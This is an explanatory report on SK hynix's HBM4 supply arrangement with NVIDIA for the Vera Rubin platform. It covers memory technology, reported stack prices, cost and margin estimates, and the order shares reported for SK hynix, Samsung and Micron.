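# SK hynix's 2026 HBM4 supply deal with NVIDIA for Vera Rubin

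## HBM4, Vera Rubin and what SK hynix announced in October 2025

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory that sits beside a processor and feeds it data at very high speed. Most of it goes into chips for artificial intelligence, and the best-known buyer is the American chip designer NVIDIA. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, and Micron Technology in the United States. SK hynix is the largest of these suppliers, with 56.4% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), SK hynix's filing for a share sale in the United States.

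On 29 October 2025, SK hynix said it had completed talks with key customers on its 2026 HBM supply. Press reports then described an agreement to supply NVIDIA with HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, at about $560 a unit, but neither company has published a contract. HBM4 is the memory in Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's AI computing platform for 2026, which combines Vera central processors with Rubin graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the AI computation.

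### How HBM works

A computer's ordinary working memory is DRAM, which usually sits on separate modules and reaches the processor through a fairly narrow connection. HBM is also made from DRAM, but manufacturers thin the chips to between 30 and 50 micrometres, pile them up, and run thousands of vertical connections through the pile. A chip at the bottom, called the base die, gathers these connections and links them to the GPU across a sheet of silicon called an interposer. Suppliers price and sell HBM by the finished unit, called a stack. A stack with 12 DRAM chips is "12-high".

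Manufacturers go to this trouble because processors have outpaced memory. GPU computing power grew about 60,000-fold over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, grew about 100-fold, according to *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025), an explainer from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Engineers call this gap the "memory wall". It hurts AI in particular because a language model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece the GPU has to reread the model's parameters and stored results from the conversation so far, leaving its arithmetic units idle until the data arrive.

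NVIDIA's published specification for one Rubin GPU lists 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s). Reading the whole memory once therefore takes 15 milliseconds. A model that filled the memory and had to read all of it at every step could run at most about 67 steps a second, however fast the arithmetic. Operators can serve many users in the same step, so that they share each read, but only faster memory would raise the limit on steps per second.

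The bandwidth of a stack follows from two numbers. Multiply the count of data pins by the speed of each pin in gigabits per second (Gb/s), then divide by 8, because a byte has 8 bits. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has 1,024 data pins, and HBM4 has 2,048. At the same pin speed the newer stack carries twice as much:

- HBM3E: 1,024 × 10 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 1,280 GB/s, or 1.28 TB/s
- HBM4: 2,048 × 10 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 2,560 GB/s, or 2.56 TB/s

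Doubling the pins requires larger chips to make room for the connections. It also makes the base die hard enough to manufacture that SK hynix has the Taiwanese foundry TSMC produce it.

NVIDIA gives the 288 GB only as a total. It corresponds to eight 12-high stacks of 36 GB each, and *NVIDIA Rubin Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design Spec Issues*, an article on the hardware news site Wccftech, also lists eight stacks. A full Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs thus holds 576 stacks. Eight stacks at 10 Gb/s per pin should give 20.48 TB/s, very close to the 20.5 TB/s in *Another Giant Leap* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

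NVIDIA first advertised memory bandwidth of 13 TB/s for Vera Rubin. It then asked its memory suppliers for pin speeds well above the industry standard to catch up with its rival AMD, according to SemiAnalysis. The target rose to 22 TB/s, the figure in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, before falling to the current 19.2 TB/s. Assuming eight stacks, we can calculate the pin speed needed to reach each figure.

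| Bandwidth of one Rubin GPU | Per stack | Speed per pin |
|---|---|---|
| 13 TB/s (NVIDIA, March 2025) | 1.63 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s |
| 16.4 TB/s (HBM4 at the industry standard) | 2.05 TB/s | 8 Gb/s |
| 20.5 TB/s (SemiAnalysis) | 2.56 TB/s | 10 Gb/s |
| 22 TB/s (NVIDIA, January 2026) | 2.75 TB/s | 10.7 Gb/s |
| 19.2 TB/s (NVIDIA, November 2026) | 2.4 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s |

SemiAnalysis had expected a result similar to the last row. It understood that the memory makers were struggling to reach NVIDIA's target, and thought the first shipments would be closer to 20 TB/s. Pin speed was also a concern in autumn 2025, when SK hynix was settling its plans for 2026.

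### The statement of 29 October 2025

SK hynix made the statement alongside its third-quarter results, first in a press release and then on a conference call with analysts. The release, reprinted in DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*, has one sentence on the talks: the company "has completed discussions with key customers regarding HBM supply for next year". SK hynix also said that it had finished developing HBM4 in September and entered mass production, that HBM4 fully met customers' performance requirements, and that it would begin shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 and expand sales on a full scale in 2026.

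In Alpha Spread's transcript, *Q3-2025 Earnings Call*, chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun repeated the sentence about completed discussions. Kim was more cautious about production than the release, saying that SK hynix had finished *preparing* for mass production in September. Another executive said later in the call that production for mass supply had already started.

An analyst from Meritz Securities then asked directly for details of the contract. The executive who answered gave none, but explained why the talks had taken longer than expected. Outside factors had made it hard to fix the volume and product mix, and customers had changed their performance requirements during the talks. The executive said that discussions "over major issues" were now complete, that the 2026 supply plan for major customers was final, and that the price had settled at a level that could "sustain the current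 profitability".

That last phrase is less precise than it sounds. SK hynix had just reported a 47% operating margin for the whole company, including ordinary DRAM and flash storage, but gave no separate margin for HBM. "HBM supply for next year" also covered every generation and every major customer, and SK hynix was still selling large quantities of HBM3E. An investor could reasonably conclude that HBM would stay about as profitable as before, but nobody could work out from the statement what a stack of HBM4 would cost.

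SK hynix's announcement did not give the customers' names, the price, the volume or the terms. The Chosun Daily and ZDNet suggested that NVIDIA was probably among the customers, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 3Q Profit* (2025), published the same day. The inference was sound. TrendForce noted that NVIDIA had recently pressed its suppliers to raise HBM4 to 10 Gb/s per pin, and an SK hynix executive said on the call that customers were turning to higher speed to get more bandwidth because the pin count was fixed at 2,048. Still, AMD was also planning products with HBM4, and SK hynix spoke of customers in the plural.

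SK hynix eventually described a technology partnership with NVIDIA in its July 2026 share filing. The partnership includes memory supply and covers the Vera Rubin platform, but the description gives no price or quantity. It was announced in June 2026, so it cannot be the arrangement SK hynix had in mind in October 2025.

Journalists reported the statement in different terms. Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025) kept to "completed discussions", while Business Standard (2025), relying on the Financial Times, wrote of finalised supply contracts. An SK hynix executive also spoke of a contract. Asked late in the call about production plans, the executive said new capacity would centre on "HBM for which supply contract has already been completed". The answer was about factories and came through an interpreter, so the word "contract" is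 weak evidence that a document had been signed, but it does show that the company regarded the matter as more than an informal understanding.

### From sample to volume order

How far along a supplier is with a new memory product depends on which tests the customer has finished. The stages below draw on Korean press accounts that TrendForce summarised in November and December 2025:

1. The supplier makes a working die, an early chip that shows the design functions.
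2. It sends engineering samples, which the customer tests for performance.
3. It sends customer samples, built to the standard of mass production. When the customer pays for these near-final units, they are paid samples, and the payment suggests that performance is close to what the customer specified.
4. The customer runs its qualification tests, which for HBM4 include checks inside the Rubin GPU package itself.
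5. The customer places volume orders for mass-produced stacks.

NVIDIA's qualification tests take months to pass. Samsung delivered engineering samples of HBM4 to NVIDIA in September 2025 and expected results in November, but still had to supply mass-production-grade samples for a final qualification early in 2026, according to the Korean outlet Dealsite, cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Targets HBM4 Price Parity with SK hynix* (2025).

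Given this sequence, "completed" looks premature. On 16 December 2025, seven weeks after the announcement, the Korean newspaper SeDaily reported that SK hynix and Samsung had both begun delivering paid samples to NVIDIA, and described this as a pre-contract stage. Quality qualification was still to come, and the industry expected NVIDIA and its suppliers to set volumes and prices in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *SK hynix, Samsung Reportedly Deliver Paid HBM4 Samples to NVIDIA* (2025), which relayed the report, added that the outcome would become clear only in the middle or later part of that quarter, once the parties had formally concluded contracts. SeDaily also reported that SK hynix was still making minor performance adjustments, though industry sources dismissed rumours of a redesign.

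The same article cites another newspaper, the Chosun Ilbo, as reporting that SK hynix was supplying about 20,000 to 30,000 final samples for NVIDIA to test. If each sample was a full stack, that is enough for 2,500 to 3,750 Rubin GPUs, or roughly 35 to 52 racks. Samples on that scale would also fulfil SK hynix's October promise to start shipping HBM4 in the fourth quarter, since the company had not said whether it meant samples or volume orders.

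The October and December accounts could fit together in two ways. SK hynix and its customers may have settled a supply plan by October, with approximate volumes, a product mix and a price level, and left the formal contracts until after qualification. Or SK hynix may have announced the talks with NVIDIA as complete when their substance was still unsettled and either side could reopen them.

Production schedules make a settled plan more likely. On the October call, an executive said that HBM customers order first and the supplier produces later, because the investment is so large and the lead times are so long. A supplier in that position has to allocate next year's factory space well before the customer finishes testing. Dealsite's reporting also supports a settled plan, since by late November its sources believed that SK hynix and NVIDIA had recently agreed on a price. SeDaily applied its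 "pre-contract" label to both Samsung and SK hynix, but the label may suit Samsung better, because SeDaily described Samsung's talks as only nearing completion.

There is still a case that the talks remained open. A supplier that failed qualification, or passed at a lower pin speed than NVIDIA wanted, probably could not have held NVIDIA to the volumes in an October plan. How much NVIDIA would need from SK hynix also depended on whether Samsung and Micron passed, which nobody knew in October. The two companies seem most likely to have settled on a plan with conditions attached, so "completed" somewhat overstates what they had agreed.

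SK hynix's later statements are compatible with this. When it reported its fourth-quarter results in January 2026, it said that it was preparing HBM4 "in line with customer schedules" and that production was under way "based on customer requests" (The Korea Times, 2026). Digital Today also reported that SK hynix was mass-producing HBM4 in the volumes customers had requested. A company filling such requests is past sending samples for approval, although SK hynix could begin production before anyone had signed a final contract.

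In its July 2026 filing, SK hynix told prospective shareholders that its supply arrangements take account of its continuing partnerships with key customers, but that the two sides typically agree specific quantities and pricing "at the time of purchase", in light of market conditions and demand. It also warned that key customers may cut the quantities they buy, or delay or cancel orders, at any time. The passage covers all of SK hynix's memory products, and "typically" leaves room for an HBM4 contract with firmer terms. If NVIDIA's arrangement followed the usual pattern, though, the talks that ended in October 2025 produced a plan for the year, and the companies agreed binding quantities and prices later, with each order.

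## How the price of HBM4 was set and how it moved

No contract has been published, so the only figures for the price of an HBM4 stack come from banks, market researchers and newspapers citing unnamed sources. These figures rose from about $500 in 2025 to about $700 in February 2026. Part of that increase does not reflect a change in SK hynix's price, because the later figures are market expectations and Samsung's asking price rather than revisions of what SK hynix had agreed.

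### The route to $560

In May 2025 NVIDIA opened talks on 2026 supply with all three memory makers. Buyers had more bargaining power then, and the first HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). HBM4 was harder to make, and TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*, also from May 2025, forecast a premium of more than 30%, compared with about 20% for HBM3E at its launch.

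SK hynix agreed to supply NVIDIA with its first 12-high HBM4 in the $500 range, 60% to 70% above the price of 12-high HBM3E, according to a 2025 report by the Korean newspaper Chosun, relayed in TweakTown's *SK hynix 'drastically' raises next-gen HBM4 supply price*. SK hynix had been supplying over 90% of NVIDIA's most advanced HBM, and it closed this first round before Samsung or Micron could compete. NVIDIA then slowed the talks on further volumes. An industry official told Chosun that NVIDIA hoped to get a lower price and wanted to see how samples from SK hynix's rivals tested.

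The $560 figure dates from early November 2025, a week after SK hynix said its talks were complete. According to Deep News' *SK Hynix Gains Upper Hand in NVIDIA Negotiations* (2025), SK hynix asked for more than $500, NVIDIA resisted because Samsung and Micron were also planning large HBM4 volumes, and the two settled at about $560.

The origin of this number is unclear. Deep News credits only "recent reports". For a price in the mid-$500s, Wang and Chen's *Samsung races to seal HBM4 deal with Nvidia, targets early 2026 shipments* cites "Seoul Economy News", which is probably SeDaily, while TrendForce cites Dealsite. These accounts may all come from the same one or two people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The day after the Deep News article, Chen and Chen's *SK Hynix tight-lipped on Nvidia supply terms as HBM4 prices climb* could attribute the increase only to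 industry sources. However, Deep News reports that an SK hynix executive attributed the higher price to technical progress and input costs, which acknowledges an increase but does not confirm its size.

Chosun's percentages imply that HBM3E cost about $300, but the November reports put it in the mid-$300s. From a base of $350, a price of $500 is a 43% increase and $560 is a 60% increase.

### Costs and margins

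HBM4's larger chips raise its cost because manufacturers get fewer of them from each wafer, the silicon disc they are made on. The base die also costs more. HBM3E's base die mostly passes signals through, and memory makers can build it with their own process, but SK hynix's HBM4 base die contains logic circuits, and the company has to pay TSMC to make it.

Dealsite's sources say SK hynix's production costs rose roughly 30%, mostly because of the TSMC die. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia may raise prices as it pays Samsung double* gives 50%. Both are below the 60% rise in price, so the profit margin on a stack should have widened. To estimate by how much, we assume that SK hynix earned a 60% operating margin on HBM3E at $350, because the company does not report a margin for HBM.

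| | HBM3E | HBM4, costs up 30% | HBM4, costs up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per stack | $350 | $560 | $560 |
| Cost per stack | $140 | $182 | $210 |
| Profit per stack | $210 | $378 | $350 |
| Operating margin | 60% | 67.5% | 62.5% |

On these numbers, the extra $210 in price is three to five times the extra cost, so Dealsite understates the premium when it says it helped to offset much of the added cost.

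SK hynix had told analysts only that the price would sustain its current profitability. Deep News put the company's 2025 HBM business at about 30 trillion won in sales and 17 trillion won in operating profit, a margin of 57%, and cited an industry estimate of around 60% for HBM4. Starting from 57%, a 60% higher price and 50% higher costs would give a margin of 59%, consistent with both SK hynix's statement and the industry estimate. If costs rose only 30%, the margin would reach 65%, and SK hynix would have understated the improvement.

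HBM3E prices were also rising. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025) cites a December 2025 Chosun Biz report that the two companies had raised their 2026 HBM3E prices by nearly 20%. If that increase applied to SK hynix's $350 stack, the new price was about $420, and HBM4 at $560 cost only a third more, close to the premium TrendForce had forecast in May. TrendForce's own researchers expected the average HBM3E price to rise only slightly, so the 20% increase may not have applied to every customer.

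### Samsung catches up on price

Samsung had sold its 12-high HBM3E for roughly $250 a stack, about 30% less than SK hynix charged, but it wanted the same price as SK hynix for HBM4. Wang and Chen report that NVIDIA invited Samsung to negotiate only a week after securing supply from SK hynix. Industry sources told Dealsite that NVIDIA needed so much HBM4 that it would have to take Samsung's even at a higher cost, although a second supplier would normally help a buyer push prices down.

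By late January 2026, Dealsite's sources said Samsung had achieved parity. They also expected the price of 12-high HBM4 to exceed $600, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Supply About Two-Thirds of NVIDIA HBM4* (2026). That expectation applied to the product generally, and the article does not describe a new agreement between SK hynix and NVIDIA.

In February the Chosun Ilbo reported that Samsung was negotiating at about $700. Samsung declined to comment, and its shares rose as much as 5.4% to a record, according to the financial news site Parameter. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Masahiro Wakasugi estimated that $700 would give an operating margin of 50% to 60%. Parameter describes the price as 20% to 30% above Samsung's HBM3E, which would put HBM3E at $540 or more and is inconsistent with the $250 figure. The percentage does fit a comparison with SK hynix's HBM4, since $700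 is 27% above $550. Parameter also dates SK hynix's mid-$500s price to August 2025, two months before the company announced that it had completed its talks.

Samsung reportedly raised the price of its 4-nanometre HBM4 base die by 40% to 50% from early 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Lifts HBM4 Logic Die Prices by 40–50% Amid AI Boom* (2026). Much of that increase is presumably one part of Samsung charging another, so it is weak grounds for charging NVIDIA more.

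The $700 price probably did not become general in 2026. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, relaying the Korea Economic Daily in October, still gives approximately $600 for a 36 GB stack that year. The source is second-hand, but it is a later look at the market than the reports from January and February. The difference matters a good deal to whoever pays for a rack:

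| Price per stack | One Rubin GPU (8 stacks) | Rack of 72 GPUs (576 stacks) |
|---|---|---|
| $350 (HBM3E, for comparison) | $2,800 | $201,600 |
| $560 | $4,480 | $322,560 |
| $700 | $5,600 | $403,200 |

### How annual pricing turned against the sellers

Suppliers and buyers usually fix HBM prices for a year at a time, while ordinary DRAM contracts follow the market each quarter. In 2025 the annual arrangement looked like an advantage for SK hynix, which had a good price and a customer for a whole year of output. Then prices for DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM in servers, began to climb.

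On 29 October 2025, the day SK hynix announced that its talks were complete, TrendForce forecast in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E from the first quarter of 2026. By June 2026, TrendForce estimated in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that 64 GB DDR5 server modules had indeed overtaken HBM in that quarter, in both revenue per wafer and profitability.

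HBM can sell for much more per bit than DDR5 and still bring in less revenue per wafer. TrendForce expected HBM to take about 22% of all DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only about 9% of the bits. At those shares, an HBM wafer yields roughly a third as many bits as another DRAM wafer, so each bit has to sell for nearly three times as much to bring in the same revenue. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E cost more than four times as much as DDR5. By December 2025, TrendForce expected it to cost only one to two times as much by the end of 2026.

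At $560 a stack, HBM4 had almost no protection against a rise in ordinary DRAM prices. A 36 GB stack holds 288 gigabits, so $560 is $1.94 per gigabit. S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts' consensus in January 2026 was for SK hynix's ordinary DRAM to rise from $0.40 to $0.70 over the year, figures that make sense only as prices per gigabit. If ordinary DRAM sold for $0.70, HBM would have to sell for about $2.00 per gigabit, or $575 a stack, to earn as much revenue per wafer. The reported price was therefore already slightly too low on January's forecasts, before most of the year's increase had happened.

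TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites estimates from the Korean outlet Bloter that by August some DDR5 prices had nearly quadrupled within a year and HBM's margin was about 40 percentage points below DDR5's. If HBM's margin were still 60%, as it was the previous November, DDR5's would have to be 100%, which is impossible. Either HBM's margin was noticeably below 60% by then, perhaps because Bloter's estimate covers all suppliers and the older HBM3E, or the 40-point gap is too large.

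SK hynix has acknowledged the direction of the change, though. When the company reported an 80% operating margin for the third quarter of 2026, up from 47% a year before, its chief financial officer said new terms would narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM. HBM had kept roughly the margin SK hynix promised in October 2025, or somewhat less, while the rest of the company's memory business had become far more profitable.

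### Prices for 2027

With the 2026 contracts running out, suppliers could argue in the next round that HBM customers had to pay at least what the same wafer would earn as DDR5. They could also point to reports that NVIDIA planned to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. Bloomberg said the increase would cover Vera Rubin and its predecessor, Grace Blackwell. NVIDIA had less reason to resist higher memory prices if it could pass them on to Microsoft or Google. Fubon Research estimated that even if the HBM4 in a Rubin system cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E, NVIDIA could hold a gross margin of 75% to 80% by raising system prices.

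Forecasters agreed that prices would rise but not by how much. In July 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought prices could more than double. In late August, Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* (2026) put the increase in the average selling price at 44%. Analysts cited by Bloter expected contract prices to rise by more than 50%, and UBS projected an increase of about 79% in the average price. On 29 September, TrendForce forecast an increase of 121%.

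TrendForce's forecast increase of 121% is an average across all HBM, so it includes the shift from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4 as well as price increases for each product. Samsung's HBM3E cost roughly $1.50 per gigabit in 2026, according to *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (Moon, 2026). HBM4 at $560 to $600 per stack cost $1.94 to $2.08 per gigabit, so even a complete switch to HBM4 would raise the average by less than 40%. Most of the forecast increase must therefore come from higher prices for the same product. Hart misreads the 121% as the increase for HBM4 alone, although the stack prices in the same article, $600 and $1,300, give a similar increase of about 117%.

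For the actual negotiations there are two sets of figures. Moon reports that Samsung asked for a price in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit, more than three times its HBM3E price, and notes that this was an asking price which Samsung had not confirmed. The investment bank Cantor heard of settled prices for SK hynix at an industry conference in early August, according to Park (2026), in *"HBM4 헐값이라더니"…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. NVIDIA would pay the least of three named customers. Cantor also heard that 2027 supply had sold out, so the prices presumably apply to that year. Converted to a 36 GB stack, they are about twice the 2026 level:

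| Figure for HBM4 | Per gigabit | Per 36 GB stack | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix to NVIDIA, earlier rumour | $2.50 to $2.90 | $720 to $835 | Market talk, before August 2026 |
| SK hynix to NVIDIA | $4.00 | $1,152 | Cantor, conference conversations, August 2026 |
| SK hynix to Broadcom | $4.50 | $1,296 | Cantor, as above |
| SK hynix to AMD | $5.00 | $1,440 | Cantor, as above |
| Samsung to large customers | $4.50 to $4.90 | $1,296 to $1,411 | Asking price in Korean media, October 2026 |

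The sources gave the rumoured price only as "mid-to-high" $2 and Samsung's request only as "mid-to-high" $4, so the table shows them as $2.50 to $2.90 and $4.50 to $4.90.

The higher figures are plausible given DDR5 prices. If ordinary DRAM rose fourfold, from $0.40 to about $1.60 per gigabit, HBM would have to sell for around $4.60 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer. This estimate is rough because only some DDR5 products rose fourfold, but it falls inside Samsung's range and a little above the price Cantor heard for NVIDIA. At the rumoured discount, SK hynix would have sold its most advanced memory for far less than it could have earned from the same wafers elsewhere. At $1,152 a stack, the memory in a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack would cost $663,552, slightly more than double the cost at $560 a stack.

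NVIDIA's remaining way to hold down the bill is to buy less memory per GPU. Since the third quarter of 2026, it has been considering 8-high stacks for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). According to Park's *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (2026), an 8-high stack costs less in total but about 10% to 20% more per gigabyte, because the cost of the base die is spread over fewer DRAM chips. At Cantor's price for NVIDIA, a 24 GB version of HBM4 would cost roughly $845 to $920.

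SK hynix announced on 28 October 2026 that it had completed talks with major customers on the volume and price of HBM for 2027. Chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun said the terms fully reflected the increased value of HBM4 but gave no dollar figure, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (Park, 2026). Kim expected the profitability gap with ordinary DRAM to narrow significantly.

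## How NVIDIA's orders were divided among SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

NVIDIA has not published how it divides its HBM4 orders, so every figure for a supplier's share comes from an analyst or from a newspaper's unnamed sources. Most estimates put SK hynix's share at about two-thirds, but these were forecasts of NVIDIA's orders, and most were made before SK hynix was shipping HBM4 in volume. By autumn 2026, Samsung may have been selling more HBM4 than SK hynix, counting all customers.

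Buying HBM4 from several suppliers helps NVIDIA bargain over price, but NVIDIA also needs more than it can safely take from one company. NVIDIA vice-president Ian Buck said on 1 December 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month (Park, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Each rack uses 576 stacks of HBM4, so these shipments require more than 576,000 stacks a month. Each Rubin GPU needs all eight of its stacks, so a bad batch from a sole supplier would delay GPUs worth far more than the missing memory.

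### Three designs for one specification

All three suppliers make the same 12-high, 36 GB stack, but they build it differently. DRAM makers label successive manufacturing processes with letters, so 1c is one generation newer than 1b. Newer processes make smaller circuits, which can run faster or use less power, but they usually yield fewer working chips at first.

| Supplier | DRAM process | Base die | Advertised speed per pin |
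|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 1b | TSMC, 12 nm | Over 10 Gb/s |
| Samsung | 1c | Samsung's own foundry, 4 nm | 11.7 Gb/s |
| Micron | 1-beta, its equivalent of 1b | Made in-house | Over 11 Gb/s |

SK hynix combined DRAM it already knew how to mass-produce with a base die from an outside specialist. Samsung took a bigger risk by using a newer process for both parts. It told analysts on 30 October 2025 that it had designed ahead of time for the performance customers were requesting, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Completes Development of HBM4 and Ships Samples* (2025). Micron avoided paying a foundry for this generation and planned to use TSMC for the base die of the next one, HBM4E.

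These choices mattered more once NVIDIA asked for 10 Gb/s or more per pin, well above the industry standard. TrendForce wrote in January 2026 that the higher target had forced all three suppliers to revise their designs. Each revision required new samples and more tests, and TrendForce expected volume production to start at the end of the first quarter at the earliest.

A higher speed target also reduces the amount of memory a supplier can sell to NVIDIA, because finished stacks vary in speed. A stack that runs reliably at 9.5 Gb/s is well above the industry standard but would not meet a 10.7 Gb/s requirement.

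In October 2026 NVIDIA lowered the bandwidth on its Vera Rubin data sheet from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU without an announcement, leaving memory capacity and computing performance unchanged, according to Lee (2026) in *엔비디아, 베라 루빈 HBM4 대역폭 13% 하향…삼성·SK하이닉스 공급 확대 기대*. The Korean chip industry interpreted the change as a way to ease mass production, since suppliers struggle to get good yields when only their fastest parts qualify. Lee gives the old target as about 11.7 Gb/s per pin rather than 10.7, perhaps confusing it with Samsung's advertised speed.

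The new target requires only about 9.4 Gb/s, and all three suppliers advertise higher speeds. Samsung's faster design is therefore worth less to NVIDIA than it was a year earlier. NVIDIA had been delivering racks since July, so the revised data sheet may simply describe the memory already in them.

### Estimates of SK hynix's order share

The estimates below are of SK hynix's share of NVIDIA's HBM4 demand. The last column converts them into stacks at 1,000 racks a month.

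| Date | Order share | Standing | Stacks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over 75% | Meritz Securities, analyst estimate | Over 432,000 |
| Before January 2026 | Just over 50% | Earlier expectations, cited by Yonhap News | Just over 288,000 |
| January 2026 | About two-thirds, close to 70% | Yonhap News, unnamed sources | 384,000 to 403,000 |
| June 2026 | 60% to 70% | Estimates in circulation that month | 346,000 to 403,000 |

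The highest and lowest estimates differ by at least 140,000 stacks a month, or about $80 million at $560 a stack. Analysts attributed the increase in January to SK hynix's long partnership with NVIDIA and its consistently high yields in large-scale production, according to TrendForce's summary of the Yonhap report. SK hynix has never confirmed a share. In October 2026 it called itself the "priority supplier" within its major customers, as quoted in Park (2026), *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"*. That description is compatible with every row of the table.

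Readers can easily confuse these estimates with the market shares published by the research firm Counterpoint, which cover revenue from every generation of HBM and every customer:

| Share of all HBM revenue | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 57% to 50%, but this could have happened without NVIDIA giving it fewer HBM4 orders. Most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 still came from HBM3E, which Samsung and Micron also sell to companies other than NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's HBM4 purchases made up a fifth of all HBM revenue, an increase in SK hynix's share of those purchases from one-half to two-thirds would raise its share of total HBM revenue by only 3.3 percentage points. A good quarter for Samsung's HBM3E sales could easily outweigh that.

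A supplier's share of HBM revenue can overstate its share of NVIDIA's HBM4 orders by as much as it can understate it. Micron has 18% of HBM revenue but could still have no HBM4 orders from NVIDIA.

### SK hynix: from samples to volume

SK hynix technically kept its promise to start shipping HBM4 in the fourth quarter of 2025 by shipping paid samples. In late January 2026, Yonhap reported that these samples had passed final validation without problems and that the company was moving to full-scale production.

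Volume shipments seem to have started much later. *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026) cites a report by the Korean business outlet The Bell, based on industry sources, that SK hynix began mass-production shipments of 12-high HBM4 to NVIDIA at the end of June. That is six months after the end of the promised quarter and five months after the reported validation.

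SK hynix's second-quarter results are consistent with a late start for HBM4. According to S&P Global, the company's HBM shipments were 7.4% below analysts' consensus and its HBM prices were 6.1% above it. These figures include HBM3E, so they alone don't show that HBM4 caused the shortfall.

NVIDIA had delivered its first Vera Rubin racks to Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle by 21 July (Lee, 2026, *엔비디아, '베라 루빈' 시스템 공급 개시…AI 데이터센터 성능 극대화*). Memory that SK hynix shipped at the end of June could hardly have been in those racks, because the stacks first have to go through GPU packaging, testing and assembly, so the racks must have used earlier deliveries. SK hynix's December samples alone could have filled dozens of racks, so NVIDIA may well have used some of the stacks it bought as samples, from SK hynix or Samsung, in its first products.

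In October 2026 investors began to worry about the quality of SK hynix's HBM4. Some feared that problems with supplies to its main customer would push earnings below expectations, and some linked the problems to reports of postponed equipment orders. Zhang reports in *SK海力士HBM4后道设备订单推迟至明年，扩产节奏低于预期* that Ryu Hyung-geun, an analyst at Daishin Securities, called the worry excessive. Ryu accepted that there may have been some trouble in the back-end process, where SK hynix stacks and packages the chips, but considered it solvable and said it was far too early to talk about compensation.

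SK hynix answered indirectly on its 28 October earnings call. It said that its chip-making and back-end yields were among the best in the industry, that it had raised its target because HBM4 yields had exceeded the plan, and that it was shipping 12-high HBM4 on the schedule agreed with major customers (Kwon and Park, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

High yields are only partly reassuring, because a manufacturer's yield normally counts the units that pass its own tests, and a stack can pass those and still fail in NVIDIA's GPU package. The statement about the schedule is more relevant, though the two sides could have agreed on a later schedule after a delay. But nobody has publicly identified a defect, and Zhang's sources in the equipment industry said that postponed orders were not enough to conclude that production was in trouble. SK hynix probably had back-end problems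 that slowed its deliveries without stopping them.

### Samsung: a billion dollars of HBM4 and a missing order

Samsung's record looked better than SK hynix's in early 2026. In January, the Korean business newspaper Hankyung reported that Samsung had passed final qualification tests, that customers had moved from samples to mass-production orders, and that official shipments to companies such as NVIDIA and AMD would begin in February. Samsung started mass-production shipments that month and says it was the first company to do so. When it announced its first-quarter results, it said volume sales of HBM4 for Vera Rubin had begun, as Park notes.

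Samsung's HBM4 revenue had passed $1 billion by 23 June, according to Cho (2026) in *삼성전자, HBM4 매출 '10억불 고지' 선점...엔비디아 점유율 확대*. Samsung's share at NVIDIA was also growing, according to the headline.

Three weeks later, Dealsite reported nearly the opposite. Its industry sources said Samsung had not yet received a volume-production order for HBM4 from NVIDIA, and that Samsung's HBM revenue from NVIDIA had so far come only from paid samples (Wang, 2026, *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*).

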